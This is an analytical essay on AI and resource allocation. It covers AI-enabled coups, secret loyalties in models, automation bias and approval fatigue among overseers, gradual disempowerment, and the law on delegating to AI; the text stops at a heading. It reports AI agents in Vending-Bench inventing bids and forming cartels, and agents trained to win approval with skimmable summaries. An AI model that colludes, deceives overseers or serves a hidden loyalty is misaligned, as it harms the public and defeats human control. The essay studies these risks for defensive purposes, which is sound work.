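Anthropic had leverage because Claude was hard to replace. The government found another willing supplier within hours, but it gave itself six months to remove Claude and used it in a war in the meantime. That leverage made a refusal by Anthropic disruptive for the Pentagon, but it didn't let the company impose its terms.

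The government's leverage over Anthropic came mostly from the designation, because Hegseth said that no military contractor could do business with the company. Anthropic could afford to lose the contract itself, which was worth up to $200 million, because it had just reported revenue running at about $14 billion a year. A court can stop such a designation, but a smaller supplier might run out of customers before the judge ruled.

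Competition among suppliers usefully kept any one company from dictating terms to an elected government. But it also meant that one company's refusal couldn't prevent a use of AI that another company would permit. Developers can therefore block abuses of power only if most of the leading ones refuse.

### Seizing power without many helpers

Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar of the research organisation Forethought argue in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) that AI could let a very small group seize control of a country. Such a seizure would be deliberate, unlike the gradual disempowerment that Kulveit and colleagues describe.

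Leaders who break the law to take power have historically needed soldiers, police and officials to carry out their orders, and these people can refuse. When South Korea's president declared martial law in December 2024, many of the soldiers sent to parliament acted slowly and reluctantly, and lawmakers got inside and voted the decree down within hours.

The next premise is that AI will become able to do these people's jobs, including fighting. The group would then need the machines to obey it. A head of state could openly order systems built to be loyal to one person, or a developer could hide a secret loyalty in a model that government departments later adopt. Finally, a few people at a leading AI company or in government might be the only ones with access to the most capable systems, especially if AI speeds up AI research and widens their lead.

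Suppose a coup needs 100 officers, and each has a 95% chance of obeying. If they decide independently, the chance that all of them obey is 0.95¹⁰⁰, or about 0.6%. If software that always obeys replaces 90 of them, the chance rises to 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%. Real officers watch one another, so their decisions aren't independent, and a plot can survive some refusals. But the example shows how partial automation could make a coup much easier, even in an army that still has many people.

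Software that allocates supplies could help a group seize power even before any weapons are autonomous. If the group controlled the allocation of fuel and ammunition, it could leave units loyal to the government short of both without ordering anyone to shoot. Truck drivers would have no obvious reason to refuse a changed delivery schedule.

The premise about replacing soldiers is the furthest from being true. For 2026, the Pentagon requested $13.4 billion for autonomous systems, about 1.3% of its budget, and that sum includes remotely piloted drones. Toh and Ayoub also note that autonomous drones from American start-ups made errors in Ukraine and that simple jamming could defeat them. Armed forces will still need people, who can refuse orders, for years. Police and intelligence work could change sooner because so much of it is done on computers.

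Another objection is that the group's opponents would have AI too. Several companies sell capable models, and anyone can download open-weight ones. This is a good reason to doubt that a group could win by persuasion or planning alone. The objection is weaker for a group inside the government, because that group could use the army's drones and its opponents couldn't, even with equally good models.

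The plotters might also fail to control their own systems. A model trained to obey the law could refuse to help, and a less trustworthy one might pursue aims of its own. Because copies of a model tend to behave alike, what military AI will refuse to do matters as much as who commands it. A refusal could stop the whole plan at once, which no single officer could do, but a hidden loyalty would also make every copy fail together.

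The argument for this danger depends on a series of plausible steps, and nobody has good data for estimating how likely the danger is. The remedies that Davidson and colleagues propose require few enough resources to be worth adopting anyway. They include training models to refuse to help with a coup, having outsiders inspect models for hidden loyalties, and ensuring that no single person or supplier controls the most capable systems.

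### Can AI plan an economy?

A small group that controlled every allocator would still have to run the economy. The economist Friedrich Hayek argued in *The Use of Knowledge in Society* (1945) that no central planner can do this well, because the necessary facts are scattered among millions of people. A shipper, for example, knows which vessels are about to sail half empty.

Prices let people use one another's knowledge without collecting it. If a tin mine closes, the price of tin rises, and thousands of manufacturers use less tin without knowing why. The shadow prices that Kantorovich calculated serve a similar purpose inside a plan, but a planner has to know every quantity and every use before calculating them. Hayek argued that no planner ever gets all that information.

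Part of the debate was about calculation, and computers have resolved much of it. In 1967 the Polish economist Oskar Lange, who had argued against Hayek in the 1930s, wrote that a computer could solve the equations of a planned economy in less than a second. He was too optimistic. The statistician Cosma Shalizi pointed out in 2012 that the Soviet economy had about 12 million different goods, and that the time standard methods need to solve a linear programme can grow with roughly the 3.5th power of the problem's size. A plan with 1,000 times as many variables would take about 30 billion times as long. Faster chips and methods that exploit the structure of a problem have since made very large plans possible, so the difficulty of calculation alone is no longer a strong objection to planning a single industry.

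Capable AI also weakens the argument that central planners can't collect the local facts they need. Sensors can count stock, and language models can read the emails, repair notes and conversations in which people share what they know. Erik Brynjolfsson and Zoë Hitzig argue in *AI's Use of Knowledge in Society* (2025) that AI can turn local knowledge into information a distant owner can store and use, which makes centralised control more attractive. Large retailers already plan the movement of millions of products, but much of the information in their plans comes from the market prices at which they buy and sell.

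Better data collection doesn't give people a reason to tell the truth. Suppose two factories each need 50 tonnes of steel, and a planner divides the available 80 tonnes in proportion to their requests. If both are honest, each gets 40 tonnes. If one asks for 100, it gets about 53 and the other gets about 27. A market discourages this exaggeration because the factory has to pay for the extra steel. A planner could use AI to detect false claims, but the factories could also use AI to write more convincing ones, much as the agents in Vending-Bench invented rival bids.

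The strongest reply to the planners is that much of the relevant knowledge doesn't exist until people make choices. Hayek made this case in a 1968 lecture describing competition as a method of discovery. The economist James Buchanan went further in 1982, arguing that even an all-knowing planner couldn't know a market's result in advance, because people form their preferences partly by choosing. Nobody knew what the workshop's new trailer was worth until someone built one and offered it to buyers who could have spent the money on something else.

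A planner with AI could try to imitate this process by predicting what people would choose. Such predictions should work fairly well for bread and fuel, where past choices are a good guide, but they would be much worse for new products, which have no such record. The planner could also let people experiment with real money, but then those people would be making some of the decisions, and the economy would no longer be fully planned.

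AI therefore makes central planning more practical for stable goods and narrow aims, such as supplying an army or running a power grid, but it doesn't make central planning a good way to run a whole economy. Electricity dispatch combines central planning with decentralized decisions, since plant owners still decide what to offer and whether to build new plants.

Hayek's argument is little protection against a seizure of power, because people who want control may accept a poorer country in exchange for it. The Soviet government relied on central plans for about six decades, despite the faulty data that Kantorovich complained about.

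## How people can lose control of decisions they have delegated

People can lose control of an allocation even when nobody is plotting a coup or otherwise trying to take it from them. This often starts when a manager begins approving every plan without reading it. The manager keeps the formal authority to decide, but the person or AI that writes the plans makes the actual decisions.

### Why overseers sign what they haven't read

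Aghion and Tirole (1997), in *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations*, explain why a sensible boss does this. In their model, a boss and a subordinate must choose one of several projects, or none. The projects look alike at first, and some are bad enough that neither would want to pick blindly. By making some effort, the boss has a probability E of learning what every project is worth, and the subordinate has a probability e. Otherwise, they learn nothing. Whoever learns this has a favourite project, and the boss and subordinate may prefer different ones.

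For example, the boss could be a purchasing manager who understands 2% of the choices well enough to judge them (E = 0.02), and the subordinate could be an AI agent that understands 95% (e = 0.95).

| Who understands the choice | What happens | Probability | In this example |
|---|---|---|---|
| The manager | The manager picks her own favourite | E | 2% |
| Only the agent | The manager approves the agent's favourite | (1 − E)e | 93% |
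| Neither | Nothing happens | (1 − E)(1 − e) | 5% |

The agent has real authority in 93% of cases, although the manager could overrule it in every one of them.

Laziness has nothing to do with it. A manager who rejects a proposal she doesn't understand must guess or do nothing, and both are usually worse. Write B for the value to her of her own favourite and αB for the average value to her of the agent's, so that α measures how closely their interests match. Before counting the cost of her effort, she can expect

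EB + (1 − E)eαB

If α is 0.9, this comes to 0.86B. Without the agent she would get 0.02B, so signing is an excellent bargain.

The same formula shows why managers check less as agents improve. Raising E by one unit is worth B(1 − eα) to the manager. This is 0.55B with a mediocre agent that understands half of the choices, but less than 0.15B with the agent in the example. As the agent improves, a busy manager gains less by staying informed, and she will reasonably spend her time on something else. Control can therefore gradually pass to the agent even if nobody is biased in its favour.

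Aghion and Tirole assume that the subordinate's favourite plan is always worth something to the boss, but an agent that has misread a stock file can propose a plan that is worse than no plan at all. If α were −0.5, a manager who approved every plan would lose 0.45B on average. She can't tell whether her agent's plans are doing harm without reading some of them, which she has stopped doing.

Aghion and Tirole list overloaded managers and urgent decisions among the conditions that shift real authority to subordinates, and automation tends to bring both. They also see a benefit, because people show more initiative when managers seldom interfere. Overruling software presumably doesn't reduce its initiative, so an organisation that replaces staff with AI agents loses control without getting much of that benefit.

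### The arithmetic of review

The share of proposals a manager has time to judge (E) depends on how fast they arrive. Suppose a system makes 1,000 proposals an hour, the rate that US Army leaders hope to reach in targeting, and a person needs three minutes to judge each one. Judging them all would take 50 reviewers working without a break. A single reviewer can judge only 20 an hour, so E is 2% in this example.

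With 20 reviewers, the size of the targeting cell that uses Maven, E could reach 0.4, and the agent would still have real authority over 57% of the decisions. Hiring all 50 reviewers solves the problem only if three minutes is enough time to understand each case. If reviewers understand only half of what they read, E is 0.5 and the agent still decides 47.5% of the cases.

### Automation bias

Even reviewers who have time to check often agree with the machine when it is wrong. Psychologists call this automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a study of pathologists' work, describes a careful way to measure it. People answer first and then see the machine's advice, and researchers count the cases in which someone gives up a correct answer for the machine's wrong one. This separates automation bias from mistakes people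 would have made without the advice.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people used AI suggestions to label data. They were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion when the correction took extra effort or when they had a favourable view of AI. The effect of effort matters most for resource allocation, because many approval screens let a manager accept the AI's plan with one click but require a written reason for changing it, which encourages managers to accept the plan.

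*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) describes an experiment in which an algorithm's score did not make people's decisions more accurate and sometimes widened the racial disparity in them. It also cites a study of judges in Kentucky who adjusted their decisions to a risk tool's advice, then gradually returned towards their old habits. The study suggests that deference to an algorithm can wear off, at least among experienced people who keep making the decision themselves.

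Studies disagree about whether time pressure makes automation bias worse. The bias also appears when people have only one task to do, perhaps because checking the machine's answer is difficult. Giving reviewers an extra minute per proposal may therefore help little if they have no independent figures to compare it with. The experiments show that the bias is common, but none of them tested people who approve steel orders or loan portfolios, so they don't show how large it would be in that work.

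An agent that works through many steps is harder to check than a single score. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) reviews research on people who supervise such agents. Users who must keep approving prompts stop paying attention to them, a problem known as approval fatigue. Even experienced programmers take shortcuts, such as assuming an agent will do what its plan says.

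Mitchell and colleagues also warn of a feedback loop. Developers often train and evaluate agents on whether users approve of the results. If tired reviewers approve anything that reads well, training will reward confident summaries that are easy to skim, and later reviewers will find faults harder to spot. Mitchell and colleagues present this as a possibility and have not shown that it happens. It could happen without anyone intending harm, and developers could test for it.

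### Decisions at the speed of a conveyor belt

Andrew Hill and Steve Gerras of the US Army War College think human approval of AI recommendations will fail in a fast war between well-equipped armies. Their essay *Lucy in the Chocolate Factory* takes its title from a television comedy in which a worker who can't wrap chocolates fast enough hides them in her hat. Her supervisor sees no unwrapped chocolates and orders the belt to go faster. Hill and Gerras argue that officers facing a growing queue of recommendations will improvise in similar ways.

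People can lose control of delegated decisions by bundling them. An officer who approves 50 strikes as a single package clears the queue but knows much less about each strike. People can also lose control by deferring to the AI more than the procedures allow. Hill and Gerras quote an intelligence officer who worked with Lavender, a system Israel reportedly used to select bombing targets in Gaza. The officer spent 20 seconds on each target and described having "zero added value as a human, apart from being a stamp of approval".

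Officers may also change the settings without permission. They could lower the priority of some decisions, hide details to make the screen easier to read, or let the AI handle more cases alone. This is the most worrying of the three because its effects can spread. A colleague later in the process will act as if somebody is still checking cases that now go through unchecked, and the change may not appear in the records.

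Hill and Gerras conclude that commanders will have only an illusion of control, and that weapons able to decide for themselves are probably inevitable. They support their argument with testimony but don't measure how often officers behave this way. Their conclusion also assumes that a person must approve every decision at the machine's pace, which many allocations don't require.

### Sampling and approval by exception

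The share of decisions that people understand can be a misleading measure of their control, because some decisions matter far more than others. Suppose the 20 largest of 1,000 purchase orders account for 60% of the money. A manager who reads only those 20 understands 2% of the orders but controls 60% of the spending. Most large organisations already supervise their staff this way, through approval by exception.

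Its weakness is the mass of small orders below the threshold. Random sampling can cover those. If a share f of the decisions is faulty, a reviewer who reads n of them at random sees at least one fault with probability

1 − (1 − f)ⁿ

A reviewer who reads 20 decisions an hour for eight hours sees 160. If 1% of the system's decisions are faulty, the chance of catching at least one that day is 80%. If only one in 1,000 is faulty, the chance is 15%. Sampling therefore takes longer to find rare faults than common ones, and it finds both only after the decisions have been made. At the 1% rate, about 80 of the system's roughly 8,000 decisions will have been faulty by the end of the day.

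That delay is acceptable when someone can cancel an order or return the goods, but an air strike can't be undone, so the problem Hill and Gerras raise remains for the decisions that worry them most. Commanders could still set limits beforehand, such as which kinds of target the system may propose, but their control would then depend on having thought of the right limits.

Mitchell and colleagues suggest testing overseers by planting known errors among an agent's proposals and counting how many the overseers catch. This gives an organisation a rough estimate of its E. If a manager catches 3 of 20 planted errors, their approval of the other proposals is very little evidence that those proposals are sound. The organisation can then give the manager a break, different duties or more training.

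Mitchell and colleagues add that the person who approves a plan shouldn't benefit from approving it, and that organisations should stop rewarding reviewers for the number of cases they clear. These proposals are sensible and draw largely on research into older kinds of automation, but they have drawbacks. Tracking how long people spend on each approval is a form of workplace surveillance, and staff who know they are being timed may just leave the screen open longer.

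Together, these methods can preserve a good deal of control with far fewer than 50 reviewers, as long as people can still act on what they find. For example, a manager who finds a serious fault in the ordering agent needs another way to order steel.

### Why taking a decision back becomes costly

On the first day after a company delegates its ordering to AI, it could reverse the decision within hours, because it still has its planners and its old spreadsheets still work. Several things then make a reversal more expensive each year.

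Skills fade when people stop using them. In 1983 the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge called it an irony of automation that the more a machine does, the less prepared its operators are to take over when they must. Some direct evidence now comes from medicine, where researchers in Poland compared colonoscopies that doctors performed without AI before and after four centres introduced it. The share in which doctors found a precancerous growth fell from 28.4% to 22.4%. The study was observational, so a change in patients or workload could explain part of the drop.

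Judgement may fade faster than manual skill, and allocating resources depends mostly on judgement. In one study, 16 airline pilots flew a simulator without the usual automation. They still handled the controls fairly well, but many had trouble keeping track of where they were and working out what to do next.

Staff also leave, and a company that no longer needs planners won't replace them. Suppose a factory has ten planners who can run the monthly plan by hand, needs five of them in an emergency, and loses a fifth of those remaining each year. After four years, about four are left. Training one new planner a year would keep the number from falling below five. This would cost little, but the company would have to pay for it every year and might never need it.

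People can start to lose control of a decision before they delegate it to AI. Kulveit and colleagues point out that firms and workers stop investing in skills they expect AI to replace. A student who thinks software will soon do all production planning has little reason to study the subject, and the resulting shortage of planners gives firms another reason to automate.

Companies can sometimes return work to people after delegating it to AI. Klarna, a Swedish payments company, said in 2024 that its AI assistant was doing the work of 700 customer service agents. A year later its chief executive conceded that quality had suffered, and the company began recruiting people again. But customer service workers are fairly easy to find and train, whereas an air force that had stopped training planners would need years to produce experienced ones.

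Once an agent does the ordering, suppliers also start sending stock figures in the format it reads, other programs come to depend on its output, and nobody maintains the reports that people used to work from. There is little evidence on how much time and money it takes to undo these changes. The closest public figure may be the six months that the US government gave the Pentagon to phase out Claude, but that was for replacing one company's AI, not for returning the work to staff.

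Competition can also stop a firm from taking decisions back from its algorithms. An investment bank that returns to human traders while its competitors keep their algorithms will lose money on every piece of news. A study of trading in the shares of large British companies found that firms raced one another to the same order about once a minute for each share. A typical race lasted 5 to 10 millionths of a second, which is too fast for any person to take part. One firm can't slow these races down, but it can leave them, and regulators can change the rules for every firm.

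Outside such markets, the advantage of speed is less certain. Faster American strikes on Iran brought no strategic success, and most of the businesses that Andon Labs handed to AI lost money. Many managers could probably take back a decision today without falling behind, but they may leave it with the AI because they believe they can't.

### Gradual disempowerment

Kulveit and colleagues extend this reasoning from single firms to whole societies. They first claim that economies and governments mostly deliver what people want, although nothing guarantees this. Shops stock coffee because customers have money to spend, and most customers have money because somebody needs their work. They report that in the United States, consumers account for about 70% of spending and workers receive about 60% of national output.

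People maintain this arrangement partly on purpose, by voting, striking, boycotting companies and choosing what to buy. They also maintain it without trying, because the system can't run without them. A steelworks needs workers who will turn up, a treasury needs taxpayers, and an army needs soldiers who will obey. Kulveit and colleagues think this second kind of influence is easy to underestimate because nobody has ever seen a society without it.

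If AI does the work, people lose influence both as workers and as consumers. A strike can't stop a plant that runs without workers, and people who earn less have less say over what factories make. Kulveit and colleagues compare this with countries that live on oil revenue, whose governments depend less on their citizens and tend to listen to them less. The comparison supports the argument, though Norway is one exception. It was a democracy before it found oil and has remained one, which suggests that institutions built earlier can survive the change.

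AI may also act on incentives that were already bad. Suppose a factory can save money by dumping its waste in a river. Some human managers will hesitate, and some workers will tell a newspaper. An AI agent told to cut costs may not hesitate or report the dumping. Similarly, some agents in Vending-Bench formed cartels when they were judged only on their bank balance.

Problems in one part of society then spread to others. A company that grows rich through automation can use its profits to lobby for weaker rules, as tobacco companies did for decades. Remedies can also backfire. If a government taxes AI profits and pays everyone an income, it protects people from poverty but makes them rely on a government that no longer needs their taxes.

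In this argument, people end up unable to command enough resources to influence what happens, or even to look after themselves. This could happen if firms and governments keep making choices that look reasonable at the time, even if no AI system has it as a goal. Some pressures to replace people already exist. An employer pays social contributions for a human planner but not for software, and can copy a good AI agent in minutes, while a good human planner takes years to train.

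The early steps of Kulveit and colleagues' argument are fairly well grounded in history, but the later ones are predictions. When earlier machines replaced workers, people moved to other jobs. Kulveit and colleagues reply that those machines took over narrow tasks, whereas AI may come to compete with people at nearly every kind of mental work. If that happens, the past is a poor guide to whether displaced workers will find other jobs. If employers still need people for large areas of work, much of the argument fails, because it depends on people losing their bargaining power.

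### Relative and absolute disempowerment

Kulveit and colleagues distinguish two possible results. Under relative disempowerment, people stay prosperous, perhaps more so than today, but direct a shrinking part of the economy. Under absolute disempowerment, people struggle to meet basic needs in an economy that looks rich.

Suppose people direct 90 units of an economy's spending and AI systems direct 10 for purposes of little benefit to people, such as building more computing capacity. Spending by people grows 2% a year and spending by AI systems grows 15%. After 20 years, people spend 134 units and AI systems spend 164. People's spending has risen by nearly half, but their share has fallen from 90% to 45%. This is relative disempowerment, and official statistics would still show strong growth because total spending has almost tripled.

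Suppose the economy has a fixed supply of 100 units of electricity, and buyers get it in proportion to what they spend. If people's share of spending falls from 90% to 45%, they get 45 units instead of 90, even though they have more money than before. If the same happened with land, food and fuel, people would be disempowered in absolute terms, not just relative to other buyers.

The example assumes that supply never grows, which is too pessimistic. If electricity output doubled over the 20 years, people would have as much as before. The example also assumes that nobody can redirect the money the AI systems spend, and most critics of the argument would object to that assumption first.

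### Dependence in *Superintelligence Strategy*

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) gives a similar account from people much closer to the defence establishment. Eric Schmidt used to run Google, and Alexandr Wang later became Meta's AI chief. The paper treats the erosion of control as one of three ways to lose control of AI. The other two are someone deliberately releasing a dangerous agent and AI research outrunning its safeguards.

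In one account, managers first use AI to write emails, then to manage projects, and finally to run supply chains too complex for anyone to follow. They then need more AI to keep up with the AI they already have. Eventually, as with a power grid, nobody can switch the systems off without cutting off their own livelihood. Armed forces are in the same position, since a country that removed AI from its defences would expect to lose to one that hadn't.

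Both accounts rely on competition, and neither assumes that a machine seizes power. They differ over what protects people. Kulveit and colleagues argue that people are protected because institutions need them as workers, taxpayers and soldiers. Hendrycks and colleagues worry more that shutting AI systems down will become too disruptive to be a practical option. Their account is therefore easier to test, for example by shutting the systems down for a day.

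Hendrycks and colleagues give no data for their cycle, and their remedies could reinforce it. They want states to stay competitive by adopting AI-enabled weapons and carefully integrating AI into military command. They also want people to keep meaningful control, but each country that follows the advice gives its rivals another reason to hurry.

### Owners, voters and slow institutions

A company's owners can change what its AI maximises, and voters can change the law. If the steelworks' software sends too much steel to shells, the owners can lower the value it assigns to shells and get a new plan the same day. On this view, people who delegate the calculations remain in charge. Sienicki and Sienicki set a demanding standard for anyone who claims otherwise. They count disempowerment as an existential threat only if people lose their influence permanently and have no realistic way to restore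 it, and they require separate evidence for each step towards that outcome.

Kulveit and colleagues answer the point about owners with a historical comparison taken from the AI researcher Beren Millidge. England's landed aristocracy owned most of the country's wealth when the industrial revolution began, and still lost power to entrepreneurs. Ownership is weak protection when the source of wealth changes quickly. But the comparison only partly supports their argument, because the aristocrats lost power to other people, over several generations, and many of them stayed rich. It illustrates relative disempowerment far better than absolute disempowerment.

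Voters, they say, might lose their influence even if elections continue. Politicians could come to rely on AI for advice on which laws to pass, how to write them and even what the existing law says. Election winners would then mostly approve what the systems had drafted. Aghion and Tirole observe a similar pattern in companies, where shareholders have limited control over their boards and executives often rubber-stamp the projects of the divisions below them. The right to change an AI system's objective is of little use to owners or voters who can't tell what effect the current one is having.

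Control could weaken in this way, but the loss may not be permanent. Shareholders who mostly sign what they receive do occasionally revolt, usually after losing a lot of money. A visible disaster might also prompt voters to act, but control would be harder to regain if nothing visibly went wrong.

Another objection is that institutions change slowly, which leaves time to notice mistakes and correct them. There is good evidence that finance is moving slowly, since few British financial firms give AI agents broad autonomy. People may also learn when to trust agents, as they learned with search engines. Mitchell and colleagues doubt the comparison, because users only have to judge the results of a search but have to authorise an agent's actions as they happen.

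Kulveit and colleagues also doubt that institutions will keep one another in check. They all face the same incentives, so a government that ought to restrain automated companies will be automating its own offices to keep up with other countries. A slow change can also be harder to notice than a sudden one, especially while incomes are rising.

Slow change is useful if someone uses the time to measure it. Kulveit and colleagues propose tracking how many major corporate decisions are made mostly by AI, and how much money AI spends without supervision. A central bank or statistics office could start collecting these figures now, and a steady rise would be an early warning. Kulveit and colleagues regard limits on AI's authority mainly as stopgaps, because the more profit a limit costs a company, the harder the company will try to get round it.

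### AI as an overseer

Trustworthy AI could also make people better overseers. Suppose 10 of the 1,000 proposals each hour are faulty, and a second AI system reads them all and flags 20, including 9 of the faulty ones. One reviewer can read all 20 within the hour, and so sees 9 of the 10 faulty proposals while reviewing only 2% of the total. A random sample of 20 would contain a faulty proposal only about one hour in five.

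The gain depends on the two systems making different mistakes. If half of the faulty proposals come from an error that both systems share, the second system catches four or five, which is still far better than sampling. But the reviewer would never see the rest and might assume there were none. The AI chief executive of Anthropic's office shop shared mistakes with the agent it supervised.

Kulveit and colleagues accept part of this argument. They propose, among other things, AI delegates that would represent people's interests and keep up with faster systems. But they reply that making each system obey its user is not enough. A purchasing agent, a trading agent and a lobbying agent could each do exactly what its owner asked while the economy as a whole drifted away from what most people want. They also point out that people who use AI to check AI come to depend on it to understand what is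 happening as well as to act.

Mitchell and colleagues worry more narrowly that developers who train a system on people's approval will get one that people approve of but that may not tell them uncomfortable things. The researchers want independent checks on whether people really scrutinize what they approve. One such check could be to plant errors and see whether people catch them.

This is probably the strongest of the three objections, because it addresses the shortage of human attention that causes the problem. But an organisation would have to buy the second system, keep it independent of the first and leave people with the power to act on its warnings, and none of these steps would give the organisation a competitive advantage until something went wrong.

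### What specialists expect

For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Saeri, Graham and colleagues asked 272 specialists how likely 24 kinds of AI risk were to cause a catastrophe by 2030. Catastrophes included more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or a permanent slide into authoritarian rule worldwide. The study used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, see one another's answers and reasons, and may then revise their own. Its three rounds ran from September to November 2025.

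One of the 24 risks was loss of human agency, which includes people delegating key decisions to AI. The experts' average probability of catastrophe was at least 5% for all 24 risks, even if governments and companies took practical, cost-effective precautions. Two related risks scored much higher without new precautions:

| Risk | No new precautions | With practical precautions |
|---|---|---|
| Concentration of power through AI | 18% | 11% |
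| Competition that rushes unsafe AI into use | 17% | 7% |

If the second row is right, competition is one of the more treatable problems. But Saeri and colleagues note that risks with high initial scores had more room to fall.

The experts also ranked overreliance on AI, which is close to automation bias, eighth among the risks that most concerned them but only twentieth in expected severity. They seem to regard it as a common problem that rarely becomes a catastrophe by itself, which fits the experiments on automation bias fairly well.

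These percentages summarise the opinions of experts who were not randomly sampled. Some volunteered through a public form, and such volunteers may worry about AI risk more than their colleagues do. Of the 826 people whose invitations the researchers could track, 163 completed the survey. About 79% of the panel came from Europe or North America. Each expert estimated only the risks they claimed to know about, so some averages are based on as few as 34 people.

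The participants were also specialists in AI risk, not proven forecasters. In earlier studies, such specialists gave much higher probabilities to extreme events than people with good forecasting records did. The definition of catastrophe is also broad and covers both a financial loss of $100 billion and human extinction.

The five-year time limit matters more than any of this for gradual disempowerment. Five years is long enough for a cyberattack or a war, but the process Kulveit and colleagues describe could take decades. In the example where the share of spending that people direct falls from 90% to 45% over 20 years, it would still be 83% after the first five years.

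## Who may authorise delegation, and within what limits

A purchasing manager can let an AI agent order steel only because her company gave her the power to order it, and she can't pass on more power than she has. A lawful delegation therefore starts with a person or body that has the right to allocate the resource, such as a board of directors or a parliament. The rules differ between fields, but people usually remain responsible for work they hand to a machine.

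| | Who holds the power | May a machine use it? | Who answers for the result | Who can withdraw it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delaware company | The board of directors | Yes, under the board's direction | Directors and executives | The board; shareholders can replace the board |
| US armed forces | Commanders, with money from Congress | Yes, with extra approval for many autonomous weapons | The commander | Senior commanders, the defence secretary or Congress |
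| Financial firm | The board, within customers' instructions | Yes, within financial regulations | The firm, and often a named manager | The firm, its customers or a regulator |
| Government spending | The legislature and the officials it names | To advise; a final decision needs a basis in law | The responsible minister or official | The legislature, the government or a court |

### Company directors in Delaware

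More than half of America's listed companies are incorporated in Delaware. Delaware law requires a company's business to be managed "by or under the direction of" a board, and the words "under the direction of" allow the board to delegate. Directors can hand purchasing to executives, who can use software to do it. The software can't be a director, though, because the law requires every director to be a natural person, meaning a human being.

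Delaware courts let boards delegate a great deal, but not give up their responsibility for directing the company. A board could let an AI agent choose steel suppliers, but it would struggle to defend a contract that stopped the board from ever overruling the agent.

Directors also owe the company a duty of care, which requires them to inform themselves before they decide. In 1985 Delaware's Supreme Court found the directors of Trans Union, a railcar company, grossly negligent for approving the company's sale after a two-hour meeting, without reading the agreement or getting a proper valuation. A board that approves an AI's investment plan without reading it is doing much the same. But the state legislature soon let companies exempt directors from paying damages for carelessness, and most large companies have done so. Directors who rely too readily on an AI will therefore rarely have to pay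 damages themselves.

No such exemption covers the duty of loyalty, which includes a duty to oversee the company. Shareholders who sue under this duty must show bad faith, for example that directors made no attempt to set up a reporting system or knowingly ignored warnings. In 2019 the court let a case proceed against directors of Blue Bell, an ice cream maker whose products had caused a listeria outbreak that killed three people. According to the complaint, the board had no system for hearing about food safety.

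Delaware judges have been much less willing to hold directors liable for ordinary business losses than for ignoring illegal conduct. If an agent wastes $50 million on lawful but foolish purchases, the directors are probably not liable. They are more likely to be liable if the agent forms a price cartel, as several did in Vending-Bench, and the board ignores reports of it. Directors therefore have a stronger legal reason to watch for illegal conduct than for bad plans.

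The law also protects directors who rely in good faith on executives or on carefully chosen experts. It describes these advisers as people, so a director would be safer relying on an executive who had checked the AI's report than on the report alone.

The board can take back an agent's powers at any meeting. Shareholders usually can't cancel a purchase, but they can vote the directors out.

### The AI on Samruk-Kazyna's board

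In October 2025 Samruk-Kazyna, Kazakhstan's state investment fund, announced that an AI system called SKAI had joined its board as an independent member with a vote. The fund owns large stakes in the national railway, the main oil company and the world's largest uranium producer, so its board allocates a good deal of the country's capital.

SKAI's legal authority is doubtful. Kazakhstan's law on joint-stock companies, like Delaware's corporate law, allows only natural persons to be directors. Unless a special rule for the fund overrides this, SKAI's vote is only advisory, and anyone harmed by a decision that depended on that vote would have grounds to challenge it.

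SKAI's practical authority also looks small. The state owns the fund, the prime minister chairs the board, and the government could remove SKAI at any time. Even a valid vote would change the outcome only if the other directors tied. Eight human directors voting by coin toss would tie 27% of the time, and ties would be rarer on a real board because directors usually agree.

SKAI could have more influence through its analysis, which draws on the fund's documents and past board decisions, than through its vote. Directors who all read the same AI briefing may vote the way it suggests, even if SKAI's vote isn't counted. The directors would still have to answer for the result, because SKAI can't pay damages or lose a career.

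### Commanders and Congress

American commanders can delegate authority to their staff, who can use software, but Army regulations leave responsibility with the commander. Under the international law doctrine of command responsibility, a commander can be guilty of war crimes committed by their troops if the commander knew or should have known about the crimes and failed to prevent or punish them.

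This doctrine is hard to apply to machines, because software can't commit a crime or be punished. A prosecutor would have to show that the commander's own decision to use the software was criminal. That might be possible if the commander had ignored reports that a targeting system kept marking ambulances as military trucks. It would be much harder if the system failed in a way nobody had seen before.

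In the United States, Congress controls military funding. The Constitution limits army appropriations to two years, and other laws forbid officials to spend more than Congress provided or to use the money for a different purpose. Suppose an optimiser recommends moving $20 million from spare parts to missiles to make the army readier to fight. Even if the recommendation is correct, an official who moves the money without the authority to transfer it breaks the law. The programmers therefore need to enter Congress's limits as constraints, including any conditions on moving money between budget lines.

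### What rules about weapons leave out

The Pentagon's main rules on autonomous weapons are in Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems*. The 2023 version requires "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", which doesn't require a person to approve every shot. Senior officials must approve most weapons that choose and attack targets on their own, once before development and again before the armed forces use them. Exceptions include some defences against sudden missile attacks on ships and bases. The directive is department policy, so a defence secretary can rewrite it without a vote in Congress.

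In an April 2026 report, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) proposes that Congress require at least five seconds for a person to decide before an autonomous system uses lethal force. Commanders could waive the rule, and it would not apply to defences that have to react at once. ARI argues that an operator with less time would simply approve whatever the system proposed. But five seconds is hardly enough either, since the officer who spent 20 seconds on each target Lavender selected felt that he added nothing.

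ARI's other proposal, which is better, would require suppliers to show that their AI meets standards for robustness, oversight and explainability, and to list the known ways it can fail, before the Pentagon awards a contract. Buyers could then reject a badly designed system before any operator had to compensate for its flaws within seconds.

Directive 3000.09 covers only weapon systems, and the five-second rule would apply only to lethal force, so neither would govern a program that divides fuel among brigades. Yet a program that mistakenly sends no ammunition to a besieged unit could cause as many deaths as a faulty drone. ARI describes Maven's target recognition as non-lethal but "with lethal implications", and that description also fits the allocation of supplies.

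Some rules do apply to logistics software. In 2020 the Pentagon adopted five ethical principles for all its AI, one of which is that people should be able to switch off systems that behave in unintended ways. But the principles set no limit on how much fuel a program may redirect, and they don't specify which officer must approve the change. The rules on weapons apply even less to budget software. Congress votes on the Pentagon's request, but it may never see the AI ranking that led officials to leave a programme out.

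A rule based on consequences would close much of this gap. For example, any system able to cut a fighting unit's supplies to less than three days' worth could need the same senior approval as an autonomous weapon. Commanders would dislike the paperwork, so the rule should cover only the few systems that can do such damage.

### The Financial Stability Board's guidance

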